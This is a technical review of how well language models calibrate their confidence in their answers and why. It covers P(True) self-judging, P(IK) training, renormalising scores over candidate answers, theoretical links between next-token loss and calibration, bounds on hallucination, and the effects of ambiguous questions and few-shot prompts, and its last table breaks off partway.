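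The choice of which answer to judge probably matters more for the AUROC. Samples at T = 1 include some unlikely answers that a judge can reject easily. A greedy answer is usually the model's best guess, so wrong greedy answers are more plausible. The lower sampling temperature may also have made judging harder by filling the list with copies of the greedy answer, which makes a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

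PaLM's scores were probably too high overall. The error was larger on Natural Questions, where 52% of the answers were right, than on TriviaQA, where 73% were, as one would expect from overconfidence. If the scores had clustered around 0.5, the error should have been larger on TriviaQA.

The last row of the table explains most of the apparent conflict. Kadavath and colleagues showed that P(True) is informative and that examples and other samples improve it, but they did not compare it with a count of matching samples. P(True) can be informative and still be a worse choice than counting for someone who has already drawn ten samples. The PaLM result also comes from one model and a prompt that received little work, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

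### Later tests of the True or False prompt

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, doubt that any prompt can get a base model to give calibrated judgments of its own answers without further training. A base model learns to imitate human writing, but experts wrote only part of its training text, and most people are poorly calibrated on subjects they don't know well. A model that imitated all of that text perfectly would also reproduce its writers' overconfidence.

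The argument is weaker for a prompt that shows graded answers, because such a prompt resembles a marked quiz, and the person marking a quiz usually has the answer key. The accuracy of the verdicts in such texts then matters more than how well the imitated writers judge their own knowledge.

Their experiments support the argument only for prompts without graded examples. They tested base and post-trained LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Mistral models on MMLU questions with the answer options removed. When prompted to judge their own answers, more accurate models were no better calibrated and had only slightly higher AUROC. The best prompted model was much worse at ranking its answers than the weakest model fine-tuned on graded answers. Anthropic's models were also poorly calibrated without examples from the question set, so the two studies' results agree where their prompts are most similar.

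Counting matching samples did not do best in every comparison either. Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples could be well calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones very poorly. Their MMLU results are limited evidence about base models on trivia, because they average over base and post-trained models and many MMLU questions require calculation or specialist knowledge.

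*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Phi-2, a small Microsoft model released without instruction tuning, on a related task. The task was ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions where the right answer is always among the options. Phi-2's True or False score had an ECE of 0.06 or 0.08, depending on the prompt, while scores based on the probability of the answer text had an ECE of about 0.13. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the True or False score did worse, with an ECE of 0.28 compared with 0.12 for the average token probability. The better method therefore depended on the model, even on the same question set.

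Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, asked Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its responses to open-ended requests. After seeing a few examples, the base model rated each response from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Its agreement with GPT-5.4 was between 0.50 and 0.70 on three benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement, though its ratings were often too high. This was well above random guessing, but a model could beat random guessing by always predicting a typical rating. The result suggests that base models can anticipate an evaluation to some degree, but it doesn't show that they can tell a true answer from a plausible false one.

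### Training the judgement

Fine-tuning on graded answers works much better than prompting alone. Kapoor and colleagues used about 20,000 graded answers to train models to predict whether a proposed answer was correct, but 1,000 were almost as useful.

They also tested what the models learned from this training. In one version, they replaced the proposed answers with wrong ones but kept the original grades, so the model could learn only which questions tend to produce mistakes. It still did surprisingly well, though much worse than with the real answers. A trained model's judgement is therefore partly an estimate of how hard the question is. In another test, a trained Mistral model predicted the correctness of LLaMA 2's answers better than LLaMA 2 did, which suggests that judging answers well doesn't require special access to the answering model's knowledge.

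Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know", from the question alone. They define P(IK) as the share of the model's samples at T = 1 that are correct. They drew 30 samples for each TriviaQA training question, added a small output layer to the model, and fine-tuned the whole model to predict this share. On new TriviaQA questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(IK) was well calibrated and separated questions the model usually answered correctly from the others with an AUROC of 0.864.

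That figure isn't directly comparable with an AUROC for P(True), because P(IK) predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly, while P(True) judges one answer. Once trained, P(IK) takes little compute because it needs no sampled answer, but it can't choose between candidates such as Jefferson and Madison. It also transfers poorly. When the model had trained only on TriviaQA, the AUROC fell to 0.606 on a task that asks for the missing word in a passage, and nearly all its scores there were too low.

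A comparison of two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data gave some evidence that P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on questions that only it answered correctly than on questions that only the other did (0.46 versus 0.41 for the first model, 0.48 versus 0.41 for the second). The differences are small, so P(IK) probably measures general difficulty more than a model's own knowledge.

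Both methods change the model's weights and require thousands of graded answers for the best results. They show how much a model can learn about its own accuracy, but they don't show that a base model with a few-shot prompt already produces a usable estimate.

### From single verdicts to a whole set

Suppose the model judges four candidates for the Louisiana question in separate prompts.

| Candidate | P(True) | Divided by the sum |
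|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | 0.7 | 0.44 |
| James Monroe | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| James Madison | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| James Polk | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Sum | 1.6 | 1 |

At most one of four mutually exclusive candidate answers can be right, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. An evaluator can check this without an answer key. If the model's scores were calibrated, their sum would on average equal the number of right answers per question, which is at most 1. If the sum averaged 1.6 over many such sets, the scores would be too high by at least 0.15 on average. Four scores near 0.5, like those from Anthropic's models without graded examples, would add up to about 2.

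A model can be well calibrated on single samples and still assign unreliable probabilities to a set of candidate answers. Suppose that for every question a model samples the right answer 70% of the time and three wrong answers 10% of the time each, and that it gives all four a P(True) of 0.7. The score is perfectly calibrated over the model's samples, because 70% of them are right. But only a quarter of the answers are right when each counts once, and their scores add up to 2.8 rather than 1. The calibration results for Anthropic's models come from samples, so they don't show that a base model can assign reliable probabilities to every member of a set.

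Dividing by the sum makes the scores add up to 1 but, as with answer probabilities, assumes that the set contains the right answer. The 0.44 for Jefferson is best read as the probability that he is right if one of the four is. If the right answer is in the set only 80% of the time, his probability falls to 0.35. Division can also make a weak candidate look strong. If there were only two candidates, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1, they would end up with 0.75 and 0.25, even though both original scores were low.

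Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, offer a reason for the excess and a partial remedy. When a model has little information about a subject, merely seeing a claim in the prompt can make the claim seem more likely. In their example, a model that has never learned when an actor was born might give 60% to 1980 and 60% to 1990 in separate prompts. They assume that this effect inflates all answers to one question by about the same factor, so dividing by the sum cancels it:

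corrected score = P(True) / max(1, sum of P(True) over the candidates)

Dividing each score by the larger of 1 and the sum of the scores leaves them unchanged when they add up to less than 1, so 0.3 and 0.1 stay as they are. This doesn't help when the right answer is missing and the model gives high scores to several wrong ones, because the candidates together still get a probability of 1. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the sum for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was sometimes near 0 when its answer was wrong, but on average it was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Dividing by a large sum therefore lowers the confidence in many wrong answers, which improves the ranking.

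All their models were instruction-tuned. The table shows P(True) on TriviaQA before and after the correction, with candidates found by beam search.

| Tuned model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

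The correction works only if the candidates differ in meaning. If "Jefferson" were added to the set above with a score of 0.7, the sum would rise to 2.3 and the corrected score for "Thomas Jefferson" would drop from 0.44 to 0.30. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore use an entailment classifier to give less weight to candidates that overlap. Without this step, the ECE of Qwen3 8B was 0.36, higher than with no correction.

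*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses a softmax instead, which divides exp(P(True) / τ) by its sum over all candidates. The result depends heavily on the constant τ. Among the four presidents, Jefferson gets 0.33 with τ = 1 and 0.64 with τ = 0.2. The softmax scores also always sum to 1, even when all the original scores are low.

Verdicts and agreement may contain different information. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin averaged the corrected P(True) with an agreement score, the AUROC rose further in all four models, reaching 0.88 for Qwen3 8B. The corrected P(True) alone also ranked answers better than agreement did, the opposite of the PaLM result. The tuned models may have repeated their wrong answers more consistently than a base model would, which would make agreement less informative. The combination is worth testing on base models, where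 agreement is a better signal to begin with.

### Leaving room for "none of the above"

Some probability must go to the case in which all the candidates are wrong. A "none of the above" option would allow for this, but in multiple-choice tests by Kadavath and colleagues, even the largest base model chose it too rarely. Including twenty examples in the prompt did not help, although they should have shown how often the option was right.

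The same bias would make the model overconfident in its candidates. Suppose the right answer is missing from 30% of the candidate sets, but the model gives "none of the above" an average probability of only 10%. The candidates then get 90% of the probability on average, although the right answer is among them only 70% of the time. Dividing their scores by their sum makes this excess larger, because it sets the probability of "none of the above" to zero.

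A "none of the above" option can still help to rank answers. Kapikiran and colleagues listed a model's candidates as multiple-choice options, let it pick one, and used the probability of its choice as the confidence. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.56, close to chance, because a model can prefer one candidate just as strongly when all four are wrong as when its choice is right. They then added "none of the above" and ranked answers higher when this option received less probability. With Ministral-3-3B on MMLU questions, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.68. Across all question sets and two ways of using the option, it improved the ranking in 11 of 12 comparisons. These results are compatible with the poor calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found, because the probability of "none of the above" can be too low on every question and still be higher when every candidate is wrong.

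Cole and colleagues tried a similar idea with PaLM by replacing two of the six example answers in the prompt with "Unknown". On unambiguous questions from Natural Questions, the model then answered 73% of the questions and got 60% of those right, compared with 52% when it answered every question. On a set that included ambiguous questions, it still answered 95%, though fewer than half of its answers were right.

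## Why would training to predict text produce calibrated answers?

Pretraining lowers a base model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the training text. The loss has no term for confidence in an answer, yet Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models' agreement scores were close to their accuracy. Their explanation is that a miscalibrated model predicts text worse than it could, and that pretraining should already have removed such a simple fault.

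### What miscalibration costs

Suppose the training text contains many quiz questions followed by their answers. On some of these questions, the model puts a total probability of 0.7 on its top answer group, but the text gives that answer for only 60% of them. The model would predict the text better if it gave every wording in the group a little less probability and everything else a little more.

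A short calculation gives the size of the gain. Multiply the probability of each string in the top group by e^t, where a negative t lowers it, then divide all the probabilities by their new sum. If the confidence was c, this sum is

Z(t) = 1 − c + c e^t

When the text gives the top answer, the loss changes by log Z(t) − t. When it gives any other answer, the loss changes by log Z(t). If the text gives the top answer with frequency a, the average change and its slope are

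ΔL(t) = log Z(t) − a t

ΔL′(t) = c e^t / Z(t) − a

The first term of the slope is the new confidence, so the slope is always confidence minus accuracy. At t = 0 it is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so a slightly negative t lowers the loss. The loss keeps falling until the new confidence reaches 0.6, at t = −0.44, where it is 0.023 nats per question lower than at t = 0. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and this reduction makes the actual text about 2.3% more probable on average. If confidence and accuracy were equal from the start, the slope would be zero at t = 0, and no other value of t would lower the loss because the loss curve bends upward everywhere.

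The reduction in loss from correcting a calibration error shrinks with the square of the error. If a model's confidence is 0.7 and its accuracy is 0.65, correcting the confidence lowers the loss by 0.006 nats. If its accuracy is 0.69, the loss falls by only 0.0002 nats. Training therefore puts clear pressure on large calibration errors and very little on small ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They call a model locally loss-optimal for a family of adjustments if none of them lowers its expected loss. The family here contains every rule that raises or lowers the top answer group by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence. The theorem holds for any model, any way of grouping answers and any distribution of questions and answers:

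The model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated if and only if the model is locally loss-optimal for this family.

The rule can adjust each level of confidence separately, so overconfidence at 0.9 can't cancel out underconfidence at 0.3. An approximate version of the result implies that if no such rule would reduce this loss by more than 0.005 nats per question, the expected calibration error is at most 0.05.

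Local loss optimality is a much weaker property than being a good predictor, since even a model that has learned few of the answers can have it. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect larger models to be better calibrated. This is consistent with the results for base models that answered directly, whose calibration did not improve with size.

### Does pretraining remove easy errors?

The theorem does not show that real base models are locally loss-optimal, so Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that after pretraining, no adjustment the model could easily have learned would still lower its loss. Training should already have found any such adjustment.

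Two theoretical results make this plausible. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a theorem that, roughly, if small neural networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments can't improve the lowest-loss network in a somewhat larger family. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimising next-token loss leads to a model whose text a test with limited computing power can't distinguish from the training text. Such a test could detect miscalibration if, for example, the top answer appeared in 70% of the model's samples but only 60% of the real texts. However, it would first have to identify the model's top answer with limited computation. Both results also assume that training minimises the loss, which nobody can guarantee for a real model.

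Some image classifiers are severely overconfident, even though developers train them with the same kind of loss as language models. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Developers of image classifiers want as many correct labels as possible, so they often keep training after the loss on new images has started to rise. Developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

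### Foreseeing the answer

Even if pretraining removes every error that a model can easily learn to correct, this explains calibration only if miscalibration is one of those errors. Whether it is one is less obvious than it seems, because correcting miscalibration means adjusting the probabilities of whole answers, while a language model computes probabilities one token at a time. To make "Jefferson" less likely as a final answer, the model has to change the probability of the name's first token, before any of the name appears.

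Nakkiran and colleagues derive the change that each token needs. Let g be the chance that the finished answer will belong to the top group if the model writes this token next. The adjusted probability is proportional to

p(token) × [1 + (e^t − 1) g]

Suppose the model's confidence that Jefferson is the answer to the Louisiana Purchase question is 0.7, and the correct confidence would be 0.6. Then e^t is 0.64.

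| First token | Probability | Chance of ending with Jefferson | Factor | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thomas" | 0.50 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| "President" | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| "James" | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The same formula applies to the next token. After "President", the chance of Jefferson falls from 0.67 to 0.56, and its total probability over all routes is then exactly 0.6.

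Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a very small circuit added to the model can carry out the adjustment. The only extra information it needs is the model's overall confidence and the chance that each possible continuation will lead to the model's top answer. The proof shows only that the adjustment is easy to represent, and it is still a conjecture that training would find it.

The model only has to predict what it is likely to write, not which answer is correct, and this should be easy for a question with a short answer. The wording should matter little, since a model can predict that it will name Jefferson without predicting the exact sentence. This fits the finding that base models stayed calibrated when they answered in full sentences of varied structure.

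### Testing the explanation with small adapters

Under this explanation, a model should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, and calibration may fail otherwise. An evaluator can check this prediction without an answer key.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, with Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each model answered in three styles: with the result alone, in a full sentence, or after written-out reasoning. For each combination of model and style, they did the following:

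1. The base model answered every question 50 times, and a program reduced each response to its final answer.
2. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged model, to write one of these final answers straight after the question. Each weight matrix received a correction built from only eight pairs of vectors, so the adapter could learn only a fairly simple change.
3. On 2,000 questions held back from training, they measured how far the adapter's predictions were from the base model's own distribution of answers.

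The distance in the last step is the adapter's average loss minus the entropy of the base model's answers, which is the lowest average loss any predictor can have. If the base model divides its answers evenly between two numbers, the entropy is 0.69 nats, so an adapter with a loss of 0.90 is 0.21 nats above that minimum.

For the reasoning style, the adapter had to immediately give the answer that the reasoning would have led to. It was trained on the base model's answers, right or wrong, so it was learning to predict the model's answers rather than to solve the problems.

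As predicted, the model's calibration error was low in those of the 15 combinations where the adapter came close to the model's own distribution. The distance and the error were both large only when the model wrote out its reasoning or when the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in sentences.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Much of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers, which also differ in other ways, such as length. The smallest model gives stronger evidence, because it was poorly calibrated in a style where the larger models were well calibrated, and its adapter also did badly. All the models came from one family, and all the questions were mathematical. The test would be easy to repeat on TriviaQA, where the distances should be small for almost every base model if the explanation is right.

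### Why written-out reasoning spoils calibration

Base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on both GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but its share of the samples was often well below 100%. The same models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately, so mathematical content alone does not explain the underconfidence.

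If a solution has ten steps and the model has a 4% chance of a slip at each one, about 66% of its samples reach the right number. If the slips lead to many different wrong numbers, the right one is nearly always the most common. The model then has a confidence of 0.66 in an answer that is right almost every time.

Correcting this would lower the loss, but the correction is hard to learn. At every step, the model would have to favour the tokens that lead to its most common final answer, and it can't recognise those tokens without first doing the rest of the calculation. Written-out reasoning is useful because it lets a model reach answers that it couldn't produce immediately, and the model can't foresee those answers for the same reason.

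The argument explains why calibration can fail here, but not why the models were underconfident rather than overconfident. It also doesn't rule out calibration after reasoning. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test models with written-out reasoning on TriviaQA or SimpleQA, where most questions require little reasoning. A question that combines several facts might behave more like a mathematics problem if the model wrote down the intermediate facts first.

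### Why the questions must resemble the training text

The theorem links calibration on a set of questions to the loss on that set. Pretraining lowers the average loss over a large mixture of text, and trivia questions are only a small part of it. A model could therefore be calibrated over the whole mixture and still be miscalibrated on trivia.

Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on two equally common kinds of question, and it answers 60% of the first kind and 80% of the second correctly. It is perfectly calibrated over both kinds together, and no adjustment based on confidence alone lowers its loss. An evaluator who tests only the first kind finds it overconfident by 0.1. If the model can tell the two kinds apart, pretraining should remove both errors, because lowering its confidence to 0.6 on the first kind and raising it to 0.8 on the second reduces its loss by about 0.024 nats per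 question.

Nakkiran and colleagues extend their theorem to models that answer several kinds of question. A model is calibrated on all of them at once if and only if no adjustment based on both its confidence and the kind of question lowers its loss. In practice, the model has to predict its own answers and identify the kind of question. They expect models to be able to identify the kind in their experiments, since trivia questions look very different from school mathematics problems. Each kind must also be common enough in the training text for the reduction in loss to matter.

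Some question sets fail these conditions. If a researcher keeps only the questions that a model got wrong, the model can't detect this filtering from their wording, so it can't lower its confidence to match. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, fails for a different reason. The loss depends on what the training text says, so a model trained on many repetitions of a popular error lowers its loss by predicting that error with high confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on this set. The problem is smaller for ordinary trivia, because printed quiz questions usually come with the right answer.

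### Why a calibrated model still gives false answers

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that, for certain facts, a base model that matches its training distribution must produce false statements at a predictable rate, even if every statement in the training text is true.

Kalai and Vempala use "calibrated" in a different sense from the one used so far. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between samples that fail to match a given distribution and confidence that fails to reflect correctness. Nakkiran and colleagues measure the second. Kalai and Vempala's definition is closer to the first. It requires that a group of statements, each generated by the model with probability z, also have an average probability of z in natural text. A model can meet this requirement without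 matching the text exactly, since it may give the same probability to statements that differ in frequency.

The proof is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It has three steps.

1. Some true statements will turn up in future text but are missing from the training text. Their share of future statements is roughly the share of training statements that appear exactly once. To see why, remove one training statement at random. If it appeared only once, it is now new to the rest of the collection, just as a future statement might be.
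2. A calibrated model gives unseen statements about the same total probability as natural text does. If 20% of the training statements appear once, this is about 20%.
3. Among the unseen statements, the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, and the model has no means of telling them apart. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements.

With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text, the result is

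false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when the collection is large and falsehoods outnumber facts by many thousands to one.

The bound uses the facts that appear once in the training data only to estimate how many other facts are absent from it. The model may have memorised the facts that appear once, and the bound does not imply that it gets them wrong.

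Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to models that respond to a prompt and may answer "I don't know". Their main example is birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The earlier bound says almost nothing here, because its third term is 300/364, or 0.82. The newer one, again with 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

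Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, E is the number of wrong answers to each question, N is the number of examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.20 and 100 million examples, a calibrated model gets at least 18% of the questions wrong. The bound can't be much higher, since Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate is about 20%.

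They derive this from a more general link between generating text and judging whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as a crude fact checker that accepts a response if the model assigns it a probability above 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. Suppose this checker accepts 10% of the errors and rejects 10% of the valid responses.

Each accepted error has a probability above the threshold, so together they make up at least 10% of what the model writes. If the model is calibrated, the checker rejects about another 10% of its output. Almost all of these rejected responses are errors, because there are too few valid responses for those below the threshold to add up to much probability. The model therefore writes errors about 20% of the time, twice the checker's error rate of 10%. A calibrated model will write some false birthdays if no checker can tell them from true ones.

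The quantity δ compares only the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold with the share of real text that those responses make up. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, for the same reason as in the derivation above. If the model scaled all these probabilities up or down together, the slope of its loss would have size δ, so unless δ is zero, some rescaling would lower the loss. This pressure should make a base model's confidence informative, but it also makes the model produce false statements about facts that it never learned.

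These two effects are compatible. If a calibrated model is asked for a birthday it has never seen, it might spread its probability evenly over the calendar. Its confidence of 1/365 in each date would be exactly right, but the date it wrote would almost certainly be wrong.

The bound probably matters little for TriviaQA. It does not apply to facts that appear many times in the training text or that follow from a rule, such as sums. Kalai and Vempala point out that even references to books and articles usually appear more than once, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. Most trivia answers have their own Wikipedia pages, and the facts about them are likely to be repeated widely. When a model gets these questions wrong, it more likely lacked the capacity to store the fact or did not learn it from the examples it saw.

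### Is calibration to blame?

The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests that a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration, and Kalai and colleagues agree that this is possible in principle. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise responds "I don't know" never makes a false statement, but it models natural text very poorly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that false statements are inevitable only for base models.

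*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) examined this trade-off in a controlled setting by deliberately miscalibrating models. Concentrating their probability on facts they had learned well reduced the rate of false statements.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that the essential cause of falsehoods is innovation rather than calibration. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Under the same kind of assumptions, a model that innovates almost certainly produces some falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Without innovation, it produces none. Calibration matters because it forces a model to innovate whenever the training text is incomplete. A miscalibrated model avoids falsehoods only if its miscalibration limits it to statements it has already seen. More training data does not eliminate falsehoods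 as long as the model still innovates.

Kalai and Vempala also point out that the framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could have produced. For a model trained on Wikipedia, everything absent from Wikipedia therefore counts as false. The framework further assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but real facts can often be inferred from other facts. For example, a model that has read that someone eats the same lunch every day can correctly guess what they ate on Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala accept that models may make fewer errors in such cases. They add that the minimum error rate might also be lower for real text, where each document contains several facts.

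In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) raise an objection that applies to both lines of argument. The probability that people write something is not the probability that it is true. They cite evidence that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. They would prefer models to state their probabilities explicitly in the answer. The objection is weaker for quiz questions, where the text after the question is normally meant to be the correct answer. The measured calibration of base models on TriviaQA suggests that the two probabilities are close in this setting.

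Wagner and Abend also point out that matching a distribution is a poor way to give correct answers. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. It is right 58% of the time if it samples its answer from these probabilities, and 70% of the time if it always gives the first answer. Giving only the most common answer, as in the tests of agreement scores, removes the errors from random sampling. It doesn't prevent errors on a birthday the model never saw, where every date is equally likely and the model can avoid an error only by withholding the answer.

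## Which questions and prompts spoil the calibration?

The tests that found base models well calibrated averaged over thousands of questions and used a few fixed styles of prompt. Someone asking a single question in their own words can't rely on that average. The question may be vague, the examples in the prompt may bias the model towards certain answers, or the model may be regularly too confident on the subject. Researchers have measured only some of these effects on base models answering open-domain questions. Much of the other evidence comes from classification, multiple choice or post-trained models.

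### Questions with more than one meaning

A model can be unsure of an answer because it doesn't know the facts or because it doesn't know what the question means. Cole and colleagues call these epistemic and denotational uncertainty. Asked "Where does the new fallout game take place?", a model has to decide which game is meant before it can recall the setting. The probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is then a sum over the possible readings *d*:

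P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) × P(d | q)

The effect of ambiguity on calibration depends partly on which answers the grader accepts. Suppose a question has two readings, which people intend 60% and 40% of the time, and the model knows the answer to each. If its probabilities match those frequencies, it gives the answer to the more common reading a probability of 0.6. A grader who knows which reading each person meant will mark that answer right 60% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A grader who accepts the answer to either reading will always mark it right, so the model will look underconfident by 0.4.

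Cole and colleagues tested the largest PaLM model on AmbigQA and SituatedQA. For AmbigQA, annotators took ambiguous questions from Natural Questions and wrote out each reading with its answer. The test set also included unambiguous questions. In SituatedQA, the answer depends on an unstated time or place. The prompt had six solved examples, three of which stated a reading of the question before answering, so that the model could do the same. An answer counted as right if it matched the answer to any reading.

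| Question set | Accuracy | ECE, likelihood | ECE, repetition | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, unambiguous | 52% | 0.141 | 0.103 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| AmbigQA | 45% | 0.316 | 0.120 | 0.731 | 0.821 |
| SituatedQA, time | 36% | 0.223 | 0.119 | 0.757 | 0.797 |
| SituatedQA, place | 36% | 0.221 | 0.120 | 0.759 | 0.800 |

The calibration error of repetition (the share of samples that match the greedy answer) hardly changed, but the calibration error of likelihood more than doubled on AmbigQA. Likelihood also became much worse at ranking answers.

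Length may explain much of likelihood's failure. When a model writes out its interpretation of the question before answering, the extra text lowers the likelihood, a problem Cole and colleagues mention. Another of their experiments suggests how large the effect can be. When PaLM wrote a long answer before the short one on unambiguous questions, the ECE of likelihood rose to between 0.42 and 0.47, while that of repetition stayed near 0.08.

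Grading the same answers more strictly shows whether the confidence scores were too high or too low. The stricter grading accepted only the answer to the interpretation of the question closest to the one the model had written. On the time questions, this lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 29.1% without changing the confidence scores. The ECE of likelihood fell by 0.066, the same amount as accuracy, as it would if likelihood were too low at every level. The ECE of repetition rose by 0.048, so repetition was mostly too high. The other two sets show the same pattern. Repetition's overconfidence may come more from the sampling temperature of 0.5 than from the ambiguity.

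A model that recognised ambiguous questions could ask users what they meant, but PaLM could barely recognise them. Cole and colleagues tried counting how many samples disagreed, checking whether the model wrote an interpretation of the question before answering, and prompting it to write "Ambiguous" or "Unambiguous". The best method was right on 58% of the questions, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous. Samples can disagree because the model is unsure what the question means or because it is unsure of the answer, and counting disagreements can't separate the two. Cole and colleagues also suspect that nearly all questions are ambiguous to some degree. For example, the answer to the seemingly clear question "Who won more games between the Packers and the Bears?" depends on the date.

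A model's hidden states may contain more information about a question's ambiguity than its answers reveal. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that several uncertainty scores from Llama 3.1 8B detected AmbigQA's ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 or 0.55. Simple classifiers trained on the model's hidden states reached 0.71 to 0.73. On TriviaQA, where a language model labelled about 16% of the questions underspecified, the classifiers did no better than the scores, at about 0.55. The models were post-trained, so these results may not hold for base models.

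Staliūnaitė and colleagues also found that uncertainty scores predict errors better on unambiguous questions. They cite a 2025 proof by Tomov and colleagues that agreement among samples is guaranteed to track missing knowledge only if the question itself leaves no uncertainty. They also cite experiments in which such scores performed almost at chance on ambiguous questions. PaLM's repetition score did far better on AmbigQA, but that test was easier because nearly half the questions were unambiguous and the grader accepted a correct answer to any reading of the question.

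Questions with a clear meaning but several right answers cause a different problem. A model asked to name one of the nine countries that border Germany might give each a probability of 0.11, although any of them would be right. *MAQA* (2024) reports that questions with several answers lowered AUROC much more than the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA did. Quiz writers usually avoid such questions, but people using a search engine have no reason to.

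### The examples in the prompt

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that the choice and order of the examples in a few-shot prompt could change what GPT-3 answered, although the examples are supposed to show only the form of the answer. Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as labelling film reviews positive or negative. With four examples in the prompt, reordering them could move the 2.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 54%, close to guessing, to 93%. The model tended to choose labels that were frequent in the prompt or came near its end. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the reviews negative.

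A prompt can distort a model's probabilities while leaving their ranking almost intact. With one prompt, GPT-3 classified 67% of reviews correctly when a probability above 0.5 counted as "positive". Raising the threshold to 0.68 increased accuracy to 94%, because the model could tell positive from negative reviews but gave too much probability to "positive".

To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with "N/A". A neutral model would give each label 50%, but in one case GPT-3 gave 62% to "positive". They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". They call this calibration, as in zeroing a scale, and judged it by accuracy, which rose by up to 30 percentage points. Higher accuracy does not show that the corrected probabilities match how often the answers are right.

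The closest test to open-domain question answering in "Calibrate Before Use" was LAMA, where the model completes statements such as "Obama was born in" with a single token. Half of the 2.7-billion-parameter model's answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, when only a quarter should have. The model favored answers from later examples more strongly, giving the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth's 16.1 points too often. It also tended to choose common names, such as "America", when the right answer was a rare one.

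This copying should be less of a problem with trivia prompts, because the answers in a mixed set of examples rarely fit the next question. A model asked for a capital is unlikely to repeat the name of a planet from an earlier example. The risk is greater if all the examples ask for capitals. Drawing new examples for each question, as in the PaLM tests, spreads the bias across the question set but doesn't remove it from any single answer.

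The number of examples in the prompt also affects calibration. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA base models with zero to eight examples. The tasks were classification and questions with a small set of possible answers, and confidence was the probability of the answer token. The table gives the ECE of the 30-billion-parameter model on four of the tasks.

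| Task | No examples | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
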